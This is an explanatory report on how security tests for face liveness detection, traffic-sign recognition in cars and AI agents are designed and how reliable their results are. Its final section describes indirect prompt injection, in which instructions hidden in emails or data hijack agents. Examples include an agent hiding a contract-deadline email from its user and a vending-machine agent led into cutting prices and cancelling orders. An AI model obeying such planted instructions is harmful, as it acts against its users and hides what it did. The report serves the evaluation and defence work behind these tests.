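Laboratories follow ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard covers how to prepare the fakes, run the test and report the results. Testers group fakes by how they are made, so silicone masks from one recipe count as one kind even though each shows a different face.

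Certification schemes add the pass marks. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) comes from an industry association that develops ways to sign in without passwords. It covers sensors in phones and other devices and, since 2024, remote identity checks by face. Only laboratories that the Alliance has accredited can run the tests, which go roughly like this:

1. The company chooses the system's settings, which then stay fixed, and hands the system over.
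2. The laboratory enrols 15 people. For a remote identity check, it photographs their identity documents.
3. It selects 14 kinds of fake, four of them tailored to the product's technology, and the Alliance approves the selection.
4. It makes one fake of each kind for each person, 210 in total, and checks their quality, for instance by trying them on a system without a detector.
5. It presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per kind and 2,100 overall. An attempt succeeds if the whole system accepts the fake as the real person.
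6. It has at least 25 genuine users try the system ten times each, and counts how often the system rejects them.

| Certificate | Successful attacks allowed per kind of fake | Successful attacks allowed overall | Limit on rejected genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, lower security | 15% (22 of 150) | no limit | 7% or 5% |
| Device, higher security | 7% (10 of 150) | no limit | 7% or 5% |
| Remote identity check | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) | 7% or 5% |

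The stricter limit on rejections applies to certificates that require more test users, except for remote checks that rely on a photograph of the document.

Most tests of AI systems lack several parts of this procedure. The draft standard prEN 18282 lets a provider choose its own attacks and pass mark, whereas two companies with the same FIDO certificate have faced similar tests. The quality check also prevents a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a jailbreak study, which counted a harmless request as an attack. Face recognition makes some of this easier because the system either accepts or rejects the mask, so nobody has to judge whether the attack succeeded.

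The scheme also has weaknesses. It concentrates on attacks that need little expertise. The laboratory must give the company its recipes for the fakes well before the test, so the company could tune its detector to them. The genuine users in the test have to be familiar with the system and motivated to succeed, while a real bank customer may use it only once. One of the document's current editors is from iProov, which sells face verification.

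The limits apply to single attempts. FIDO requires remote identity checks to allow each user at most five attempts, but recommends turning this cap off during the test. If a fake succeeds 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, a fraudster with five attempts has about a 30% chance of getting in (1 − 0.93^5). The certificate does not cover how many fraudsters will try.

### Why each error rate needs the other

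Testers report two error rates for a fake-face detector, because it could avoid either type of error alone by rejecting or accepting every face. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector classifies as live faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it classifies as fakes. A detector usually gives each image a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold stops fewer genuine users but lets more fakes through.

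Unlike the APCER, FIDO's attack rate covers the matcher as well as the detector. A mask might fool the detector but not look enough like the victim for the matcher to accept it. This counts as an error in the APCER but not in FIDO's rate, so a buyer cannot compare the two directly.

A system may also fail to respond. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), by the testing laboratory iBeta, lists a separate rate for genuine users who get no response. FIDO counts a fake that gets no response as a failed attack, which is reasonable only if the system responds to real people.

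In NIST's 2023 evaluation, the results depended strongly on the kind of fake. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The tests used only stored images and videos, so the algorithms could not prompt anyone to blink or turn their head. The table gives the best result for each kind of fake when the attacker was trying to impersonate someone. The two results in each row often come from different algorithms.

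| Kind of fake | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images raise an alarm | Genuine images that raise an alarm when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

NIST did not name the fakes that most developers had trouble detecting. It also tested concealment, in which people try to hide who they are, for example to get past a watchlist. In this test, the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images. Combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation. Developers submitted these algorithms in early 2023, so the results are a poor guide to current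 products.

They still show why a bank needs to know how common attacks are before it sets a threshold. Suppose 100,000 people a year use an identity check and 100 of them are attackers with type 4 fakes. With the first setting in the table, 13 attackers get through and 999 genuine customers trigger false alarms. With the second, 1 attacker gets through and 19,980 genuine customers trigger false alarms. The second setting therefore stops 12 more attackers but raises about 19,000 more false alarms. If there were 10,000 attackers, it would stop 1,200 more of them and raise about 17,000 more false alarms, which might well be worth it. Ngan and colleagues suggest limiting false alarms where attacks are rare, as at automated border gates, and limiting missed attacks where fraud is expensive, as with bank accounts.

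Newer government results come from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security ran with human participants. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 12 passive systems, which work without the user's help, and six active ones, which ask the user to do something. Eight of the passive systems met the requirement for genuine users, but only one met the requirement for attacks. It missed 1.7% of the attacks and stopped fewer than 0.5% of the genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but also stopped about 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit.

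### No successes in 150 attempts

Suppose a laboratory presents one kind of mask 150 times and the system never accepts it. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^150. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^150 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

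The true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 2%. A common shortcut called the rule of 3 gives this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. FIDO uses the same method for the matcher's errors, but at 80% confidence. This replaces the 3 with 1.61 and would lower the bound here to 1.1%. For attacks, FIDO compares only the observed rate with the limit. A system that accepts 10 of 150 fakes passes the 7% limit, although its true rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

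In practice, the 150 attempts are not independent, because the laboratory uses 15 masks ten times each. If one mask is unusually good, several of its ten attempts may succeed. A standard correction gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

effective attempts = 150 / (1 + 9*r*)

*r* is the correlation between attempts with the same mask, from 0 (none) to 1 (all ten have the same result). With *r* = 0.2, the 150 attempts count as about 54 independent ones and the bound rises to 5.4%. With *r* = 1, they count as only 15 and the bound is 18%. The 2% bound is a best case, because *r* can't be estimated from a test with no successes.

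A laboratory could also pool the results for all 14 kinds of fake. If none of the 2,100 attempts succeeded, the rule of 3 would give a bound of 0.14%. But this bound applies to an attacker who uses all 14 kinds equally often. A real attacker will prefer whichever kind works best, and the bound for any single kind is still 2%.

None of these bounds covers a kind of fake that the laboratory did not try. The calculation treats the attempts as a random sample of the attacks it describes, and nobody can sample fakes that have yet to be invented. Even a small change in how a fake is presented can raise error rates. Ngan and colleagues tested photographs and screens with the edges and the attacker's hands in view, then zoomed in until only the picture was visible. Error rates rose for all the algorithms, and in the concealment test the best algorithm's share of missed attacks went from 0.9% to 6%.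 A laboratory that had tested only the wider view could have reported a low bound that did not hold for the same photograph held closer to the camera.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data before the system analyses it. The replacement could be a deepfake, an AI-generated video of the victim's face. The attacker can do this on a computer with software that imitates a webcam, but it is harder on a phone, where it usually requires changes to the phone's own software. A detector that looks for the edge of a mask or the frame of a tablet may find nothing wrong, because the attack uses neither object.

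The established tests barely cover injected deepfakes. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only fakes shown to the camera, and Ngan and colleagues left injection out of their evaluation. FIDO added deepfake videos to its presentation tests in 2023. For injection, however, a company seeking certification only has to describe its protections, and the laboratory checks that description but doesn't attempt an attack. A FIDO certificate is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand injected deepfakes.

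CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) is a European specification written to fill this gap. CEN approved it for provisional use in October 2024, initially for three years. After two years, CEN asks its members whether to make it a full European standard.

ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) proposes an international standard with nearly the same structure. It distinguishes the injection method, such as a fake webcam, from the injected material, such as a deepfake. Developers need defences against both, because an application cannot reliably verify that its data came from a real camera.

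One such defence is to ask the user to make movements in a random order. If there are only two possible orders, left then right or right then left, a video prepared in advance will be correct half the time, and an attacker with five attempts has a 97% chance of matching the order at least once. With 100 possible orders, that chance falls to about 5%. An attacker who generates the deepfake live can respond to the instructions, but live deepfakes usually have more visible flaws.

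The ISO/IEC proposal has three levels of testing:

| Level | Kinds of injected material | Injection methods | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | none | the developer's own assessment, or 2–3 days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | at least 10 | at least 2 | 25 days |
| High | at least 15 | at least 3 | at least 30 days |

At the upper two levels, the laboratory also carries out at least 300 genuine attempts. The system's rejection rate has to match the developer's stated figure, and the draft recommends a maximum of 15%, more than twice FIDO's higher limit. A system could therefore pass while rejecting 45 of 300 genuine attempts.

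FIDO tolerates 10 successes in 150 attempts, but under the ISO/IEC draft a system fails if the laboratory gets one attack to work and can repeat it. An attack does not count if its effort rating, a score for how hard it is to carry out, is above the level of the test. The stricter rule makes sense because an attacker who has found a way to inject video may be able to reuse it against many customers, while a mask imitates only one person. But the draft does not fix the number of attempts for each kind of material, so a buyer cannot calculate a bound on the success rate, like the 2% for masks, unless the laboratory also reports how many attempts it made.

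Neither document gives the number of real attempts. CEN cites security agencies in France, Germany and Spain, among others, that have identified injection attacks as feasible, but this does not show that such attacks are common.

The ISO/IEC draft also contains an exception that could make a pass misleading. If the laboratory finds no way to inject anything in the time allowed, it need not prepare any deepfakes or other material. The system can then pass even though nobody has tested whether it recognises a deepfake. If an attacker later finds a way to inject video, the bank will have no evidence of how well its remaining defences work. A buyer should ask how many injected videos reached the detector during the test.

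## Driver-assistance cameras and ratings of attack effort

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of such cameras in cars from at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. A model identifies each sign, and the car shows it to the driver or, in some cars, reacts to it. An attacker can try to use a printed sticker to hide a stop sign from the model, or a poster to make it detect a sign that isn't there. The EU and many countries outside it require carmakers to assess possible attacks on a new car before they will approve it. The usual method rates each attack by the effort it takes, not by how often people are likely to try it.

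### Approval under UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a type of vehicle. In the EU it has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the VCA, the British approval authority. The current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), defines risk as the potential that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm. This definition does not mention probability, unlike the AI Act's.

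An authority first certifies the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer then carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protects the vehicle against the risks it finds and tests the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle. It must focus on risks that the manufacturer rated high, but may test others. The manufacturer's ratings therefore influence which attacks the authority tests. If a manufacturer rates sign attacks as a low risk, the manufacturer may be the only one to test them.

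The regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, but altered traffic signs are not among them. The closest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of what a sensor measures, with a magnet near the gearbox as the example. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so they still have to assess altered signs. In 2022, a workshop of regulators concluded that the list should not become a checklist and that the regulation worked mainly through threat analysis (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022)).

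The outside check is fairly short. The criteria in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), published by Italy's transport ministry (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili), allow at most three days for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests on the vehicle. Assessors give each requirement 0, 1 or 2 points, and the vehicle needs an average of at least 1.7 with no zeros. It can pass with a 1 on up to 30% of the requirements if the repeated tests also go well.

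### From probability to effort

ISO/SAE 21434, a standard from 2021, describes how carmakers can do the threat analysis. Regulation 155 does not require it and mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe its steps, which for sign recognition would look roughly like this:

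1. Identify what needs protection, such as the correct reading of signs.
2. Describe the damage if it fails, such as a collision at a junction, and rate the impact on safety, money, the car's operation and privacy.
3. Work out how an attacker could cause the damage, step by step.
4. Rate the feasibility of each route as high, medium, low or very low.
5. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

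For the third step, Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022), in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, warn that feasibility ratings and risk values can be inaccurate if the analyst ignores the attack's path through the vehicle. A misread speed limit matters much more in a car that changes its own speed than in one that only displays the limit.

Feasibility replaces the probability used in many other methods. *Attack Feasibility*, a page by itemis, which sells threat-analysis software, explains why: "attackers don't roll dice, they choose the path with the least effort".

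The standard offers three ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give these values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
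| Knowledge of the target | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for up to a day, 4 for up to a month, 10 for longer |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if custom-made, 9 for several custom-made tools |

The total score falls into one of five bands. Scores of 0–9 give a feasibility of 5 (the easiest attacks), 10–13 give 4, 14–19 give 3, 20–24 give 2, and 25 or more give 1. ISO/SAE 21434 has only four ratings, so a carmaker has to merge two of these bands.

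The points come from ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation manual for the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Common Criteria evaluators use the score to decide whether a product withstands attackers up to a chosen level of effort. The ISO/IEC draft on injected deepfakes similarly excludes attacks that require more effort than the level of the test. Using the score as a pass mark requires no assumption about how often attacks happen. Carmakers use it to calculate a risk, where it is easily mistaken for a probability. Abouelnaga and Jakobs call it the "likelihood" of the attack path when they describe the last step.

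### Scoring two stickers

Suppose one attacker designs a sticker against a traffic-sign model that anyone can download and hopes it also works on passing cars, while another tunes a sticker to one commercial car. The points below follow the published table, but the judgements behind them are only illustrative.

| Factor | Generic sticker | Tuned sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
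| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | The sign is on a public road: 0 | Needs a car of that model for up to a month: 4 |
| Equipment | Computer and printer: 0 | Test car and private site: 4 |
| Total | 4 (feasibility 5) | 18 (feasibility 3) |

An early experiment supports some of these judgements. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, trained their own models on a public set of German signs and used them to design altered speed limit signs. Each image took one to four minutes to compute. They knew nothing about the car's model and could see only its final answer, and at first they expected fewer than 5% of their designs to work on it. After tuning the method, they consistently fooled the car in drive-by tests. The attack needed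 no secret information, but it needed specialists and a car to test on.

The rating of the generic sticker is fairly stable. If the work takes an expert a month, the score rises to 10 and the feasibility falls only from 5 to 4. The tuned sticker can end up in any of the five bands:

| Assumption about the tuned sticker | Score | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has published a working design, and a layperson copies it in a day | 0 | 5 |
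| The attacker already owns the car and has somewhere to test | 10 | 4 |
| As in the first table | 18 | 3 |
| The attacker also needs a supplier's restricted documents | 21 | 2 |
| The attacker also needs sensitive details of the model | 25 | 1 |

A manufacturer who assumes that attackers need the model's internal details can therefore report the lowest feasibility, although the attack by Morgulis and colleagues worked without them. An assessor should ask in particular for the evidence behind the knowledge score. The rating can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes an attack design, which saves everyone else most of the effort. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current and to report on new attacks at least once a year.

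*PSP Framework* (2023) criticises the standard because carmakers cannot adapt its fixed weights to their vehicles, which can produce misleading results. For the tuned sticker, vague categories are a bigger problem than the weights. Classifying a borrowed car as "specialised" rather than "standard" equipment changes the rating by four points, and Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that the standard does not define its values exactly.

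The rating also depends on the method used. The standard has another option that rates attacks by how far away the attacker can be, with remote attacks rated the most feasible. The generic sticker would get a low feasibility rating under this method, because someone has to walk up to the sign to apply it, but the highest rating on the points table.

The threat analysis in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of rating attack effort. It rates the feasibility of using a sticker to make a vehicle look like empty road as medium, because this "needs physical proximity", and the feasibility of poisoning the training data as high, because of "easy injection". On the points table, however, poisoning is hard, because an attack that requires an expert (6), sensitive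 knowledge (7) and more than a month of access (10) already scores 23 points before counting the time.

Some manufacturers' training data could still be easy to poison. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues from two EU bodies, describes cars that send confusing images back to the manufacturer for retraining. An attacker without inside access could put up misleading signs for these cars to photograph. The "easy injection" rating might therefore be right for a company that retrains on such images but wrong for one that uses only data it collected and checked itself.

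### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether generic stickers work on real cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from 2023 and 2024, each from a major brand, and did not name them under an agreement with the manufacturers. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five functions to attack. The team tried three published methods for hiding signs and designed stickers with each method on two public AI models, for 30 combinations of function, method and model. They drove past each sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

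Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both worked in all three runs:

| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates did not predict which method would work best, since the method with the highest published rate never succeeded. The overall rate also describes the risk to any one driver poorly, because two of the stickers hid the stop sign from car 2 every time, while nothing worked on the other cars.

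With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

#### Cars that remember signs

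Wang and colleagues found a design feature that may explain many of the failures. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Once such a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until it has passed that location.

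To hide a sign from a car with this memory, an attacker has to fool the camera for the whole approach. To make it see a fake sign, fooling it once is enough. If the approach consists of *m* moments in which the car could recognise a sign, and the attack works with probability *x* in each, then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With *x* = 50% and five moments, the chance of success is about 3% for hiding a sign and about 97% for faking one. Reporting only the average success per video frame would give 50% for both attacks.

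The team applied this idea to success rates measured at different distances. On research models that the attacker knew fully, the average success rates of the three hiding methods fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%. On unfamiliar research models, the average across the methods fell from 39% to 13%. Fake signs made with SIB had a calculated success rate of 64% on unfamiliar models. The team did not try fake signs on the four cars, so the low success rate in its road tests is only weak evidence about fake signs.

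The calculation treats each moment as independent. A sticker that fools the camera now will probably fool it a second later too, so attacks that hide objects may succeed more often than the calculation predicts.

The team drove at only 5 mph for safety, which may have made the cars with memory look more resistant to attack than they would be on a road. If a camera can read a sign from 40 metres away, it has about 18 seconds to do so at 5 mph but only 3 seconds at 30 mph. An attack that has a 90% chance of working in each second would hide the sign on 15% of approaches at 5 mph and 73% at 30 mph.

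Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. Car 1 was the only one without it, and every attack on it still failed, while car 2 had it for both kinds of sign and was the only car the team fooled. The models in the other cars may differ more from the public ones than car 2's does.

#### What the tests do to the score

The points are meant to measure the effort a *successful* attack takes. The generic sticker's score of 4 is therefore reasonable for car 2 but too low for the other cars, where the attacker would have to keep working until something succeeded. That attack would be more like the tuned sticker, which scores 18. A manufacturer has to test its own car to know which score applies.

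Even for car 2, a score of 4 may be too low. None of the three earlier teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks from the papers and consult the original researchers. This suggests the attack needed an expert, at least until somebody shared the finished design.

### Attacks that people do not notice

A driver or road worker may spot a strange sticker and report it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on vehicle vision, including several that are harder to notice. Reflective patches can look harmless by day and disrupt sign recognition only when headlights hit them at night. When a camera records its image line by line, flickering LEDs can add stripes that a person looking at the same scene cannot see. Posters that resemble an ordinary road surface can make a car detect an object that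 does not exist.

Some of these attacks need special equipment and would score higher than a printed sticker. But an attack that nobody notices can stay in place for weeks and affect many more cars. The five factors cover the effort of setting up an attack, not how long it lasts, so an analyst would have to include duration in the impact rating.

### Low effort without much gain

Altering a sign can take almost no effort. Dede and colleagues describe an experiment in which a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made Teslas read it as 85 mph and accelerate. Anyone who knows where to put the tape could repeat this, so the attack gets an effort score of 0. But most people have no reason to try it. The attacker cannot easily choose who drives past, and the tape affects only cars whose cameras it fools. Someone who wants to cause a crash could instead remove a stop sign, which would endanger every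 driver.

Abouelnaga and Jakobs list motives for attacks on vehicles that an earlier European project, EVITA, considered. These include insurance fraud, faster journeys, harming a driver, terrorism and gaining a reputation as a hacker. Reputation may be the most plausible motive for altering signs, but a hacker can earn it by filming a demonstration on private land. The greater danger could come afterwards, when other people copy the published design.

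Mileage fraud is also on Regulation 155's list of threats. If it takes a proficient person (3) with restricted knowledge (3), specialised equipment (4) and a day with the car (1), it scores 11, which makes it harder than the generic sticker. It could still easily be more common, because a dishonest seller can make money from every car.

The claim that attackers choose the path with the least effort is reasonable when the paths lead to the same goal. A thief who wants a particular car will probably choose the easiest way to steal it, but will not necessarily put stickers on stop signs instead just because that is easier. Effort can help a manufacturer compare two ways of stealing a car, but to compare theft with sign attacks, the manufacturer also needs some idea of what each attacker gains.

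Safety regulators could reasonably reply that one person with an unusual motive is enough to cause a fatal crash, and that no test of a car can rule out such a person. Motives can also change during the many years that a car stays on the road, especially as cars take over more of the driving. Dede and colleagues argue that manufacturers should build defences against these attacks, even though the attacks are complex, because the consequences are severe. The US regulator of medical devices similarly asks how easily someone could exploit a weakness, without estimating how often anyone will.

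This reply is most convincing when a defence is affordable. Dede and colleagues suggest, for example, comparing the camera's reading with a digital map. A car that reads 85 mph on a road mapped at 35 could then ignore the sign or warn the driver. A manufacturer should not be able to justify leaving out such a check by claiming that nobody would bother to alter a sign.

But ignoring motives has a drawback when testing time is limited. If an authority has two days to repeat tests, each hour it spends on stickers leaves less time for attacks that criminals already profit from. The authority could require protection against every attack that might kill someone, whatever the motive, and then use evidence about motives and past attacks to decide which protections to test most thoroughly.

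The yearly reports under Regulation 155 could supply some of this evidence, but they may miss altered signs. A car that overlooks a stop sign detects nothing to record as an attack, and one that misreads a speed limit records what looks like a normal reading. Manufacturers could instead look for places where many cars' camera readings differ from the map, and send someone to inspect the sign.

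## AI agents hijacked by the text they read

An attacker may be able to hijack an AI agent that reads email just by sending it a message, whereas fooling a car's camera requires designing a sticker and putting it where the camera will see it. An agent works in a loop. Its harness passes the user's request to the model, which replies with a command, such as one to open the newest email. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the model's working text, and prompts the model for the next step. An attacker's instructions in the email (an indirect prompt injection) therefore end up beside the user's request, and the model may carry them out with whatever access the user has given it. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

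Users may not notice that an agent has been hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does so and returns a summary that looks normal, so the user misses the deadline. The agent's log would show what happened, but these logs are long and few users read them.

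### A simulated inbox

Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agent hijacking. It imitates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. A test runs like this:

1. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's messages.
2. The tester plants an instruction for a different, harmful task in something the agent will read along the way.
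3. The agent works with simulated tools, so it cannot send real emails or move real money.
4. The tester checks whether the agent completed the harmful task.

Software can do most of this check by searching the agent's recorded commands for the harmful one, which largely avoids the errors AI judges make.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST. CAISI staff first spent several days extending AgentDojo and fixing bugs in its scenarios. They then tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time.

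CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured success on the others. The attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. A buyer who saw only the earlier 11% figure would have badly overestimated the model's security.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. In the mildest, the agent sent a harmless email to a stranger. In the most elaborate, it emailed the user's five largest files to the attacker, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the computer. They succeeded much less often at stealing the files, which would do far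 more damage than the harmless email. Estimating harm therefore requires the rate for each task, because the average gives the harmless email as much weight as the ransom demand.

### Public competitions

A few government testers can try only a limited number of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invites the public to attack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition the company held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. Participants could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read. Hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct messages.

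The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model usually worked on less resistant ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks could be reused with little change. One required an attacker only to insert the harmful task, and it worked for 58% of the tasks on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

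Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later competition, which covered only hidden instructions. To count as a success, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give no sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

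Attacks again transferred mostly in one direction, from more resistant models to weaker ones. The team replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer therefore learns little about a resistant model by replaying attacks written for weaker ones. CAISI, an agency that helped with the analysis, also reports this pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

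A competition's result also depends on who takes part. The most widely effective group of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 attacks in it came from one participant. If this person had not entered, some of the models would have looked safer.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could read the whole conversation between the user and the agent, and they knew which command they had to trigger. A criminal would have to guess much of this. However, participants could not send a second message in response to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. This is too strong, because a better attacker with the same information soon did better.

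### Attackers who know the defence

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added warnings to the model's instructions, and others trained the model on examples of attacks, filtered its input or used hidden checks to detect injected text. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

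The team used adaptive attacks. In the automated versions, a program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and varied the most promising ones. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model that its developers had trained to resist injection, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the new attacks 96%, so the training had given it almost no protection against an attacker who kept trying.

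Developers can train a model to resist the attacks in a fixed list, and similar ones, without making it resistant to others. But Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker with plenty of computing power could break each defence, so their success rates are not estimates of what an ordinary criminal would achieve. They accept that filters are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

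In their experiments, people were more successful attackers than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. By July 2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people in at least one setting. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models while training those models to resist it. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had analysed and let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

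GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then used its attacks on the live machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The test covered only one machine, whose owner had agreed to it, but it shows that attacks that succeed in a simulation can also work on a real product.

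### Ten attempts at 5%

Someone who can send an agent one malicious email can usually send ten. By the same calculation as for repeated tries at a face check, ten independent attempts at 5% each succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 40%

With 100 attempts, it is over 99%. Measured rates usually rise more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

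| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%. After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 34% of the scenarios, and after 100 attempts in 63%, almost exactly as measured. The real differences between scenarios are no doubt more gradual. But the formula overestimates the attacker's success over repeated attempts whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios and the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next.

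CAISI's experiment fits this explanation. When its staff tried each attack on the five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%.

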